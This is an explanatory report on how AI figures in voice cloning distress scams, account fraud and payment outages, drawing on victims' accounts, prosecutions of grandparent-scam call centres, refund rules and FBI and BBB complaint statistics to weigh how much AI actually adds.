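# Voice cloning scams, account fraud and payment outages: how AI affects everyday financial risks to households

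## How the three harms work and where AI enters

Voice cloning scams, account fraud and payment outages can make a household lose money or temporarily lose access to it. In a voice cloning scam, a caller uses synthetic speech to pass as a relative and asks for money. In account fraud, a criminal opens an account under a false identity or takes over a customer's existing one. In a payment outage, people cannot pay or reach their money because a bank, network, power or software system has failed. Public discussion often links all three to artificial intelligence (AI), but they also happen without it, so it is hard to determine how much AI adds.

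### Making a voice clone

A voice clone is synthetic speech that a model generates from a recording of a particular person to sound like them. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia and Zhang, 2018) describes a design from Google that is still the easiest to follow. It has three parts, which the researchers trained separately.

The speaker encoder is a neural network trained on noisy recordings to tell thousands of people apart by their speech. Given a few seconds of a new person talking, it produces an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. Another network, the synthesiser, takes typed text and uses the embedding to shape how the words sound. It produces a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a sound wave that a loudspeaker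 can play. The system needs no retraining for a new speaker, so a short clip is enough. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) recounts that older methods needed a large set of recordings from the person and much labour for every voice.

Newer systems use the recording in different ways, though the differences hardly matter to the person who answers the phone. *RSE-TTS* (2026) describes a system that compresses the recording into eight lists of numbers, while VALL-E, a Microsoft model from 2023, keeps the recorded speech itself as context for the new speech. A related technique, voice conversion, takes another person's speech and changes its timbre to the target's while keeping the words.

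Sun and colleagues report that noisy or mismatched clips can introduce flaws or background sound into a cloned voice, and that accents scarce in the training data are reproduced less well. Systems built on embeddings also captured rhythm and emotion poorly, which would make it harder to fake a crying grandson, but the newest models give finer control over style.

The claim that a few seconds of audio can produce a voice clone is often merged with the claim that a clone can pass for the real voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones can sound as real as human voices, and they describe synthetic voices as fairly easy and cheap to make. But they gave the software about four minutes of read sentences per speaker and screened and cleaned the output, so their finding doesn't show that a short clip from a birthday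 video would work as well.

Experiments on whether people can tell cloned voices from real ones report two figures. The hit rate is the share of cloned voices that listeners call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real voices that they wrongly call fake. Neither figure is much use alone, because a listener who calls every voice fake has a perfect hit rate but would also reject real calls from her family.

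### The distress scam

A voice clone would be most useful against a family in a distress scam, in which someone calls or sends a message claiming that a relative or friend is in an emergency and needs money at once. This is also called the grandparent scam or the family emergency scam. Public guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes how the scam usually unfolds. An invented victim, Ruth Talbot, illustrates the stages. She is 74, lives alone and has a grandson called Ben.

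The scam begins when Ruth's phone rings and a young man says "Grandma, I need money for bail", the opening line in the FTC's *Grandkid and Family Scams* (2023). He may have found Ben's name on social media or through a relative's hacked email account, guessed it, or waited for Ruth to say it. Ben's number may even appear on her screen if the caller uses caller ID spoofing, which makes a call show a false number.

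The caller then tries to make Ruth panic, saying there has been a crash, an arrest or an operation and she must act immediately. The caller may hand over to a supposed lawyer, police officer or doctor to make the story more convincing. Ruth is also told to keep the call secret from Ben's parents. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* explains that scammers demand secrecy because other relatives might recognise the scam. Finally, the caller asks for fast payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, a payment app or the numbers on the back of a gift card, all of which are hard to reverse.

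A cloned voice can help with the contact stage and perhaps with the panic. It doesn't help with the other stages, and the scam worked for years without it. The FTC explains the call in its 2023 leaflet without mentioning AI, and in its longer guidance it lists voice cloning as one tactic alongside the fake lawyer. In a separate consumer alert, the FTC presents cloning as an addition to a familiar call and says the scammer needs a short clip, perhaps from something posted online, and a cloning program. The fake lawyer deserves more attention than he gets. He can do most of the talking, and he doesn't need a cloned voice because Ruth has never heard him before.

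The standard defences should also, in principle, work equally well against a clone and an actor, because none of them requires Ruth to judge the voice by ear. One is a call-back, in which Ruth hangs up and rings Ben on a number she already knows is his. Another is a code word, a secret word or phrase that the family agreed on beforehand to prove who is calling. The FTC also suggests asking a question that only the real Ben could answer, such as where he spent last Thanksgiving. However, people may not use these defences when they panic.

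### Stolen, invented and seized identities

Criminals can commit account fraud without frightening anyone over the phone, and Ruth may not learn of it for months. Three versions of this fraud are easy to confuse.

Suppose a thief buys Ruth's name, date of birth and Social Security number, stolen in a data breach, and uses them to get a new credit card. That is a stolen identity. The person on the application is real, and the lender's letters about unpaid debt will eventually reach her.

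The thief could instead keep only her Social Security number and attach it to "Karen Doyle", born in 1988, with a new phone number and a rented mailbox. Karen is a synthetic identity, a person invented from real and made-up details in order to open accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* divides these details into primary and supplemental elements. Primary elements, such as a name, birth date or government number, usually identify one person when combined. Supplemental elements, such as an address, email or digital footprint, make the identity more believable but cannot establish it alone. Fraudsters use synthetic identities to borrow money they don't intend to repay, hide a bad credit history, get a job or a flat, or launder money. They can build up an identity over time before profiting from it. If the thief borrows as Karen and disappears, the lender takes the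 loss, and there may be no victim who knows enough to complain.

In an account takeover, a criminal takes control of Ruth's existing account. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes a common route, in which someone claiming to work for her bank calls or texts about a suspicious purchase and gets her to give up her login details, including the one-time passcode the bank has just sent her. The criminal then logs in on the real website, resets the password and wires the money out, often to an account linked to a cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals also use fake copies of the bank's website, sometimes buying search advertisements so that these appear near the top of the results. The alert reports more than 5,100 complaints of this kind to the FBI since January 2025 and, although it describes the scheme in some detail, does not mention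 AI.

The distinction affects which protections work. A credit freeze is a block on a person's credit file that stops most lenders from opening new credit in that name. It makes it harder for a thief to get a card as Ruth, but it doesn't prevent a takeover, because the account is already open. Its effect on Karen Doyle is less certain, since she applies under another name.

AI could in theory help with any of these, for instance by forging a document, generating a face for an online identity check or cloning a voice for a bank's telephone line, but a stolen password works without them.

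### Who bears the loss

What happens to Ruth's money afterwards often depends on who made the payment. If a criminal gets into her account and sends himself $2,000, the payment is unauthorised, but if he tricks her into sending it herself, it is authorised. This second kind of fraud is called authorised payment fraud, and the distress scam is normally an example of it.

In the United States, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. *Payment Scams* (2024), a report by the congressional watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that federal law generally does not require banks to reimburse customers who were tricked into authorising a payment. This had not changed by March 2026, when Rust told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2026), on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, that any relief for scam victims came from providers'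 voluntary decisions.

Customers are much better protected when a payment is unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household finance, counts a transfer as unauthorised even if the thief made it after tricking the customer out of a login or a texted confirmation code. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) adds that a bank cannot use the customer's carelessness to increase her share of the loss. If Ruth reads a scammer a passcode and he makes the transfer, the bank probably bears most of the loss, whereas she bears most of it if she makes the same transfer herself on his instructions.

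The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the tiers for a lost or stolen card or code. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft owes at most $50. If she takes longer but reports within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the unauthorised transfer, she owes at most $500. After those 60 days, her liability for later transfers is unlimited if the bank can show that a timely report would have prevented them.

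Say Ruth discovers on Monday that her debit card is missing, and a thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She calls the bank on Friday. She is liable for $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, which brings her to the $500 cap. In practice she may owe nothing, because card networks typically promise customers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exclusions.

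Refund rules differ in other countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online when she followed a false link and typed her bank login into a copy of the bank's site. A thief took about €700, and her bank refused a refund because it said she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank may try to recover the money from the customer later, but it has to prove the gross negligence.

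Britain has gone further and made refunds compulsory for many authorised payments made since 7 October 2024. Firms now reimburse 97% of the claims that fall within the policy, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The figure for all claims is 65%, which reflects exclusions such as international payments.

A committee of the European Parliament approved new rules at the start of December 2026 that include full refunds for some kinds of scam, according to *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026) in the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico. In the main case described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a fraudster poses as an employee of the customer's payment provider, and the customer reports the fraud to the police and informs the provider. That description would fit a caller who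 pretends to be from Ruth's bank but not one who pretends to be Ben.

### The path of a card payment

In an outage, the money is still there, but one of the links between the customer and the shop has failed. This can happen without anyone being deceived.

When Ruth taps her card at a pharmacy, the terminal sends the card details and the amount to the pharmacy's bank, usually through a company that handles card traffic for it. The pharmacy's bank passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to Ruth's bank. Her bank checks that the card is valid, that she has enough money and that the purchase does not look like fraud. Its approval or refusal travels back along the same route, normally within a couple of seconds. The money moves between the banks later, often after a day or more.

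Each link can fail, and the pattern of refusals gives some idea of which one has.

| What has failed | What customers notice | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's power, internet or terminal | One shop cannot take cards | Cash, or the same card elsewhere |
| The merchant's bank or its processing company | Many shops refuse all cards at once | Shops that use another provider, cash machines |
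| The card network | Cards of one brand fail in many places | A card of another brand, bank transfers |
| The customer's bank | One bank's customers have trouble everywhere, perhaps in its app too | A card from another bank, cash in hand |

Several links in the payment chain may depend on the same telecoms or cloud computing company, so one fault can take them all down. Some card payments can still go through during a fault. Some terminals can accept a payment offline and send it later, at some risk to the shop, and a card network can approve purchases for a bank it cannot reach, within limits the bank has set in advance. Bank transfers and banking apps run on other systems, which can fail while cards still work.

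### Three roles for AI

"AI was involved" can mean several things in this field, and they call for very different proof.

AI's role is strongest when the harm would not have happened without it. The clearest candidate is a mother who pays because she recognises her daughter's voice on a call her daughter never made. This is hard to show in a real case, because an investigator would have to establish both that the voice was synthetic and that the mother would have hung up on a crying stranger who used their own voice.

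In a more modest role, AI makes an existing harm cheaper or more convincing. Officials from the Secret Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, along with people in the industry, told the GAO that generative AI makes payment scams harder for victims to detect. This is informed opinion without a measurement, which would require comparing the same scam with and without AI. According to a Department of Homeland Security report that the GAO cites, deepfakes (fabricated but real-seeming audio, images or video) need not be especially advanced to mislead people. That is worrying, but if crude fakes already succeed, better ones may add less harm than their quality suggests.

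AI use is often suspected but not proven, because a report counts as AI-linked whenever the victim or an official mentions AI. Ruth may honestly say that she heard Ben's voice, but fear, a poor line and a competent actor can leave the same impression, and she is unlikely to have a recording for anyone to check. Counts of AI-linked reports therefore include some calls that involved no AI. They also miss voice clones that the victim never suspected and every case that nobody reported. The reporting rate, which is the share of victims who report a fraud to an authority, is another large unknown.

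The evidence for AI's role differs greatly among the three harms. With distress scams, researchers can at least test AI's contribution by playing cloned voices to listeners or staging a simulated call. AI's role in account fraud is harder to establish, because a bank can know exactly how much it lost on Karen Doyle without knowing whether software forged her papers. With outages, Ruth sees the same declined card whether the cause is a fault in code that a model wrote, an attacker who had a model's help, or a digger that cut a cable. Evidence of AI's role in an outage therefore has to come from what the companies and their regulators disclose afterwards.

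## What individual cases and prosecutions show

The main records of individual distress scams are victims' accounts to journalists, and sometimes to Congress, and prosecutors' descriptions of the groups that place the calls. The victims who get the most attention believe they heard a voice clone, but in the large court cases of the past few years, prosecutors describe people reading from scripts.

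### Two false kidnappings

In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran in Martinez, California, answered a call that showed a local number. She described the call in Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). When she asked the caller who he was, he said he was "someone you need to talk to". He asked whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks and claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had taken her daughter Sarah, who is 37. Del Mastro heard what she took to be Sarah having a panic attack.

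The voice told Del Mastro "I love you, mom, I'm so sorry, I'm so scared" and then cut off (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). A man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave at once. For about five and a half hours he sent her and her husband from place to place. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that she went between shops in the San Francisco Bay Area to send the money and eventually wired $5,400 to Mexico. The man then told her she would find her daughter, Sarah, at a grocery store. Sarah wasn't there, so Del Mastro rang her. Sarah, who had been at work the whole time, picked up right away.

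Del Mastro said afterwards that she "didn't question it at all" (Moneywise, *A mom sent $5,400 to scammers who cloned her daughter's voice*). The scam worked even though her husband was with her. Police were still investigating in October, and she does not expect to get the money back.

The best-known early case is that of Jennifer DeStefano, from Scottsdale, Arizona, who testified in June 2023 at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). Gizmodo dates the call she received to 20 January 2023. She was collecting her younger daughter from dance practice when an unknown number called, and she answered in case it was a hospital or a doctor. Her other daughter, Brianna, 15, was away with her father training for a ski race.

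According to testimony quoted by CBN, DeStefano heard a girl sobbing "Mom" and at first casually asked what had happened. The girl said she had messed up, then that "bad men" had her. A man demanded $1 million and later lowered the demand to $50,000, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter's Voice* (2023). DeStefano believed that she and her daughter Brianna would both die if she didn't have all the money. Before she paid anything, she heard from her husband, who was safe with Brianna, according to Courthouse News.

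In both accounts, the daughter's voice speaks only a few sentences near the start, and a male stranger makes the demands. Both scams ended when the mother got word of her daughter another way. DeStefano got word before sending any money, while Del Mastro got it after sending $5,400, and that timing may explain most of the difference in their losses.

### Whether the voices were clones

Sarah was at work, which shows that she was not on the phone, but an investigator would need more evidence to show that an AI model made the voice.

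A recording of the call would be the most direct evidence of whether the voice was cloned. An analyst could compare it with the daughter's real speech and look for traces of synthesis, although a phone line removes some of the sound and such tests are sometimes wrong. A computer seized from the caller might contain a cloning program and clips of the daughter, which would probably be stronger evidence than the recording. The caller might also confess and explain where he found the clips.

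The reporting on Del Mastro and DeStefano relies on none of these. In each case the evidence for a clone is that a mother recognised her daughter's voice. Others then repeated the claim with more certainty. The Judiciary Committee listed DeStefano as a victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", and the witness list for *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a July hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, describes Del Mastro as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". ConsumerAffairs states as fact that the voice Del Mastro heard was AI-generated, and Courthouse News does the same for DeStefano. These sources may well be right, but they add no evidence beyond each mother's judgement, so they don't independently confirm that the voices were cloned.

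Brianna had no public social media accounts but had given interviews for school and sports, according to The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI*. A scammer could perhaps have cloned her voice from those interviews. But most teenagers' voices could be cloned, so this is only weak evidence that the call used a clone.

### What a frightened listener hears

A stranger may have cried into the phone without any voice cloning, and a terrified parent may have mistaken the voice for her child's. Sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognisable, and the few words spoken are ones almost any child in trouble might say. The caller may also have told the parent whose voice to expect.

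The man who called Del Mastro asked about panic attacks before she heard one. If Sarah does have them, a stranger gasping and crying would have matched what her mother was ready to hear. But the question may also mean that the caller already knew something about Sarah, and if he had researched the family, he could also have found a recording of her voice to clone.

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. Arshad uses this to explain why clones work, but the same effect would also help a human caller who happened to sound roughly like the daughter.

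People who believe the victims reply that some heard too much, or heard it too clearly, to be mistaken. DeStefano recognised the sobs as well as the words. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer with more than 40 years in practice, told senators that a scammer had used his son's voice in February 2020 (Schildhorn, 2023, *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*). That is early for an ordinary criminal to have had a working voice clone, though Google's researchers had published their design in 2018. His case could show that criminals adopted the technology quickly, or that an experienced lawyer can mistake another voice for his son's.

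TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'* describes a call that a man reported on the social network X. The caller, posing as his wife, said she had forgotten her wallet and needed the credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He kept the caller talking out of curiosity, so fear cannot explain why he thought the voice sounded just like hers, though he found the cadence a little odd. He thought the replies came too quickly for AI and guessed that someone was speaking through a "voice filter", which would be a form of voice conversion.

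This account is better evidence of a synthetic voice than either kidnapping call, because the man was calm, had a two-way conversation and knew from the start that the caller was not his wife. But it is a single social media post, and he did not record the call.

In the short, tearful calls, a victim may be certain whose voice she heard, but that doesn't establish whether it was a clone or a stranger. Listening experiments can measure how often people confuse voices in general, but they can't show whether the voice on Del Mastro's call was cloned.

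### Inside the call centres

Court records show that human callers can pass as grandchildren on a large scale. In the biggest recent case, a grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians in February 2025. The defendants called older people in more than 40 states from call centres in and around Montreal between the summer of 2021 and June 2024, according to *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), an announcement by the IRS, the US tax agency, whose investigators worked on the case. The total loss was more than $21 million.

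One caller would pose as a relative, usually a grandchild, who had been arrested after a car crash, and another would pose as the lawyer. They often told victims that a "gag order" barred them from telling anyone, and someone posing as a bail bondsman then came to the house for the money. When Canadian police searched several call centres on 4 June 2024, they found many of the defendants calling older people in Virginia.

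Jimmy Ylimaki was among those in the building and, according to court records, played the lawyer. The IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with "grandparent scam" indictment* (2026) describes call lists on his desk with the names, addresses, phone numbers, ages and incomes of older Americans, and a script that the callers used and that had improved over time. Ylimaki later turned up in Nicaragua and pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Lapierre's *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (2026). Prosecutors have charged seven more Canadians since the first indictment, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar "grandparent scam"* (2026). Including nine people charged earlier, there are now 41 defendants.

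In a Massachusetts case involving scam calls, the defendants worked from houses in the Dominican Republic. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, who were 84 years old on average and lost over $5 million in total, or roughly $12,500 each. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Detention* (2025) includes an affidavit by an FBI agent, Terrence Dupont, that draws on messages from the defendants' phones and online accounts. Employees called "openers" impersonated the victim's grandchild, and "closers" impersonated a lawyer. Managers paid them a percentage, and a scoreboard on the wall showed how much each had brought in.

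Dupont's affidavit reproduces the openers' script. The caller introduces himself as a grandson and waits for an answer before saying he is the oldest. The pause lets the victim supply a name. If Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother from earlier, answers "Ben?", he becomes Ben for the rest of the call. He says he came to the state for a friend's funeral and had two glasses of wine at the dinner afterwards. A woman ran a red light, he hit her car, and he failed a breath test. He says he is allowed one five-minute call, that he is ashamed, and asks her to keep it between them. He also says he has money in his account but cannot get to it from jail.

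The script explains nearly everything the victim might find suspicious, except the voice. An opener calling a list of strangers cannot sound like all of their grandsons, yet hundreds of people paid. This is the strongest support for the rival explanation. It shows that a convincing likeness is often unnecessary, though not that Del Mastro or DeStefano misheard.

Unlike Del Mastro's wire transfers, the payments in the Massachusetts case were mostly in cash, which victims often handed to a rideshare driver who did not know what was in the package. In February 2023 one of the ring's collectors sent a Lyft driver to a victim's home in Agawam and told the driver that his grandmother would hand over university documents. The collectors kept around 15%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, the callers often rang again for more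 money, sometimes two or three times, and might claim that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. By July 2026 the leader and three others had pleaded guilty.

Ruth is harder to protect when she pays in cash. Her bank sees a customer making a withdrawal, and it cannot delay or recall the money she hands over at the door as it might a transfer.

Other prosecutions follow the same pattern. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) describes a ring that took more than $3 million from hundreds of victims between August 2020 and May 2021. Its couriers collected the money at victims' doors. In a New Jersey case, couriers gave victims fake receipts, according to the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (2024). In May 2026, a judge sentenced Stefano Zanetti, whose ring targeted older people around Pittsburgh, to 15 years in prison, according to Money.ca's *The 'grandparent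 scam' just cost seniors up to $3.5M*. Global News reports that his callers also posed as grandchildren.

### What the silence about AI means

Prosecutors do not mention voice cloning in their announcements of the Vermont and Massachusetts cases. Dupont lists the Dominican call centres' equipment as telemarketing software, internet telephony that made calls appear to come from American numbers, and the printed scripts. News coverage can still give the impression that AI was involved. Global News' *25 Canadians, mostly from Quebec, face U.S. charges over $21M grandparent scam* opens with a video clip about a grandparent scam that uses AI, although the charges it reports concern people making calls.

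The lack of any mention of voice cloning in either case is only moderate evidence that the rings didn't use it. To prove wire fraud, a prosecutor has to show that the defendants schemed to take money by deception over the phone, and how they produced the voice hardly matters. But investigators in both cases searched call centres or private messages, where a cloning program would have stood out. These rings probably used cloning little or not at all.

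They also had a practical reason to use a script instead of a cloned voice. The lists on Ylimaki's desk contained ages and incomes, which help a caller choose whom to call. To use a clone, the caller would also have needed to identify a grandchild for each person listed and find a recording of that grandchild speaking. The pause in the script achieves much of the same effect without this research. Software could make the research easier, so this reason may weaken with time.

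The main limitation of the court evidence is that it is old. The Vermont calls ended in June 2024 and the Kentucky calls in 2021, so a plea entered in late 2026 can describe how scammers worked two to five years earlier. Voice cloning has become easier since then. If scam rings began using it in 2025, the first detailed court files might not appear until 2027 or later.

### Which calls become cases

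Victims' accounts and court files largely agree on how a distress scam unfolds. The victim briefly hears a relative's voice, then a second person takes over, and she has to act before she can check the story. This agreement is useful evidence because a mother in California and a script from Santiago de los Caballeros are independent sources. The payment routes are also well documented, and in the Massachusetts case, records from banks and rideshare companies support them.

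Neither hearing testimony nor prosecutions give a fair sample of scams. DeStefano and Del Mastro spoke at hearings about AI, and committees holding such hearings naturally look for witnesses who believe AI deceived them. A woman who lost $5,400 to a bad impression of her daughter would be less likely to be invited. Prosecutions, by contrast, favour cases where a ring sends couriers to people's doors, because police can arrest a courier and follow the chain upwards. A lone caller who has the money wired to Mexico leaves far fewer leads. If lone callers use clones more than call centres do, court records will understate AI's share of scams even when every detail in them is correct.

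The files also contain very little about failed attempts. Investigators found more than 400 people who lost money to the Dominican call centres, but do not say how many people the openers rang. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the script's success rate or compare it with that of calls using a cloned voice.

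## What complaint and loss statistics show

Court files and victims' accounts describe how distress scams work, but they can't show how common they are. Complaint statistics cover far more people but record much less about each one. Nobody investigates most complaints, so statistics about AI usually depend on what victims chose to write on a form.

### The FBI's first count of AI-linked complaints

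The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can report an online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. The FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time. These 22,364 complaints made up about 2.2% of the total and accounted for $893 million, about 4.3% of the losses.

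The FBI applies this label when "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a mention is enough. Others have repeated the $893 million figure less carefully. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the complaints accurately in its first sentence but not in its headline. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) also ties the figure to "AI-enabled scams".

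Most of the AI-linked losses, $632 million or 71%, come from investment fraud rather than scams that imitate a relative's voice. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending an investment.

| Type of crime | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
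|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-linked complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

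Some of these losses don't fall on households. In business email compromise, for instance, a criminal typically tricks a company into wiring money to the wrong account.

The average AI-linked complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from investment fraud, which costs victims far more than other crimes and makes up a large share of AI-linked complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-linked complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

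Even within investment fraud, the average loss is higher in AI-linked complaints (about $145,000) than in investment complaints in general ($118,500). AI may have helped scammers take more. People who lose more may also write more detailed complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

### The $5 million lost to distress scams

The FBI puts distress scams in the confidence and romance category, and reports that victims claimed to have lost over $5 million to them in 2025, equal to about 0.6% of the AI-linked total. The figure may cover only complaints that mention AI, because it appears in the chapter on AI, straight after a description of voice cloning. But the FBI refers simply to "distress scams", so the figure could cover all of them, including calls made by people without AI.

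If $5 million is the national total for all distress scams reported in 2025, it is remarkably low. The Montreal call centres in the Vermont indictment alone took more than $21 million in about three years, or some $7 million a year. Low reporting could explain the gap. A grandmother who answers her landline and hands cash to a driver may not think of herself as the victim of an internet crime, and may only call the local police. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the $5 million covers every reported distress scam.

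False kidnappings are also hard to classify, because each complaint gets only one crime type. The FBI defines extortion as taking money through intimidation, possibly with threats of physical harm, which fits the call Deborah Del Mastro received at least as well as confidence fraud does. In its December 2025 alert about faked "proof of life" pictures, the FBI also uses the word "extort" for these schemes. A distress scam in which a supposed police officer demands bail could instead be recorded as government impersonation.

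But this misfiling can't account for a very large sum. AI-linked extortion losses come to $2.9 million, and much extortion involves threats to publish sexual images, a subject of more than 75,000 submissions to the FBI. AI-linked government impersonation losses come to $7.1 million. Even if every dollar in both categories were lost to distress scams, total distress-scam losses would rise only to about $15 million, less than 2% of AI-linked losses.

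That ceiling covers only complaints with a listed crime type, and many seem to have none. The types in the FBI's AI table add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868, or about four in ten, unaccounted for. The losses listed by type also fall about $95 million short of the total for AI complaints. There is also a gap in the figures for all complaints, where the crime types add up to 768,452, about 24% short of the total.

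The report's appendices don't resolve this. According to them, analysts review complaints and assign a crime type "as appropriate", which suggests that some complaints never receive one. But the appendices also describe labels such as "AI Related" as available only after someone has selected a crime type. If so, every AI-linked complaint should have a type, and the table should add up.

The FBI also gives two figures for complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. Its count of account takeovers for 2025 fell from more than 5,100 in a November alert to about 4,700 in the annual report. The FBI warns that its figures can change as analysts and investigators learn more, so it may have drawn up the tables at different times. These inconsistencies matter little for the overall shares of 2.2% and 4.3%, but they matter more for distress scams, because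 the $95 million without a crime type is about 19 times the amount the FBI attributes to those scams.

### Why victims' mentions of AI can mislead

Counts like the FBI's leave out victims who never suspected AI. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of non-profit organisations that handles consumer complaints in the United States and Canada, publishes scam reports from the public. The BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) points out that scammers often use AI in ways victims don't see, and that neither victims nor researchers can reliably tell from the final message whether AI was used. AI-detection software doesn't solve this, especially when a person has edited the text.

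Scam call centres can also switch to AI-generated voices without victims noticing. *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, from AARP, a US organisation for people over 50, includes an example from Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice security company Pindrop. His team had listened in on a West African scam operation for years, and in 2024 AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees. This is one company's account, and Pindrop sells protection against fake voices. Complaint forms would probably miss this use of AI, because the employees' voices were also unfamiliar to the people they called.

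The opposite error occurs when a victim blames AI for something a person did, perhaps because she would otherwise have to accept that she mistook a stranger's voice for her own child's. The Senate Aging Committee describes the case of Sharon Brightwell, 82, from Florida, who handed more than $15,000 in cash to a courier after a call from someone claiming to be her distraught daughter. The committee states as fact that the voice was a clone, although the story of a crash, the request for bail money and the use of a courier match the methods of the human callers in the Vermont and Massachusetts cases.

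Searching complaints for keywords also picks up reports that have little to do with AI fraud. The BBB Institute searched its reports for AI-related terms and warned that the results might include robocalls, ordinary chatbots and other automated systems. Some of the reports were about fake jobs training AI systems.

The FBI acknowledges only the first kind of error. It compares the $632 million of AI-linked investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes from the gap that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

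The two errors can partly cancel out, which makes the total look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people report a distress scam and that the callers used a voice clone in 100 cases. If 30 of those 100 victims mention AI, and so do 45 of the other 900, the official count is 75. This is fairly close to the true figure of 100, but 45 of those 75 people never heard a clone.

Now suppose the criminals behave exactly the same way the following year, but voice cloning has been in the news. This time 60 of the 100 victims mention AI, along with 135 of the other 900. The count rises from 75 to 195, although the number of clones hasn't changed.

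Differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. Among people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI, 1.6% mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of everyone else. Scammers may use AI less on older people, or older people may be slower to suspect it. Yet the 3,143 older people who mentioned AI reported $352 million in losses, about 39% of the AI-linked total, mainly because their average loss was large.

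### A 20-fold rise in two years

Researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analysed 531,000 fraud reports from AARP's telephone helpline and the BBB's website for a study published in December 2025. AARP reports that scams which victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold between 2023 and 2025. Lisa Reppell, who co-wrote the study, told AARP that the increase coincides with the arrival of AI.

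AARP does not give the number of reports before the 20-fold rise, so the increase alone does not show how common these reports are. They could have risen from 50 to 1,000 or from 2,000 to 40,000, which would be either a negligible share of the 531,000 reports collected (about 0.2%) or a substantial one (about 7.5%).

Greater awareness of AI alone could also produce a rise of this size. In 2023 most people had only just heard of tools like ChatGPT, and few would have thought to mention AI in a complaint. If one victim in 200 mentioned it that year and one in ten did so in 2025, the count would grow 20-fold without any change in what the scammers did. The BBB Institute also found a notable increase in references to AI, and says it may reflect more AI scams, more public discussion or both. Both seems most likely, since it would be surprising if criminals had ignored a technology that became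 so cheap and easy to use. But the 20-fold rise is a poor measure of how much their use of it grew.

The FBI's figures can't settle the question, because the bureau did not track mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024. Complaint counts can also rise steeply for other reasons. Phishing and spoofing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while all complaints from that age group rose by 37% in 2025. Changes in how people or the FBI's analysts categorized complaints probably explain part of the jump in phishing and spoofing.

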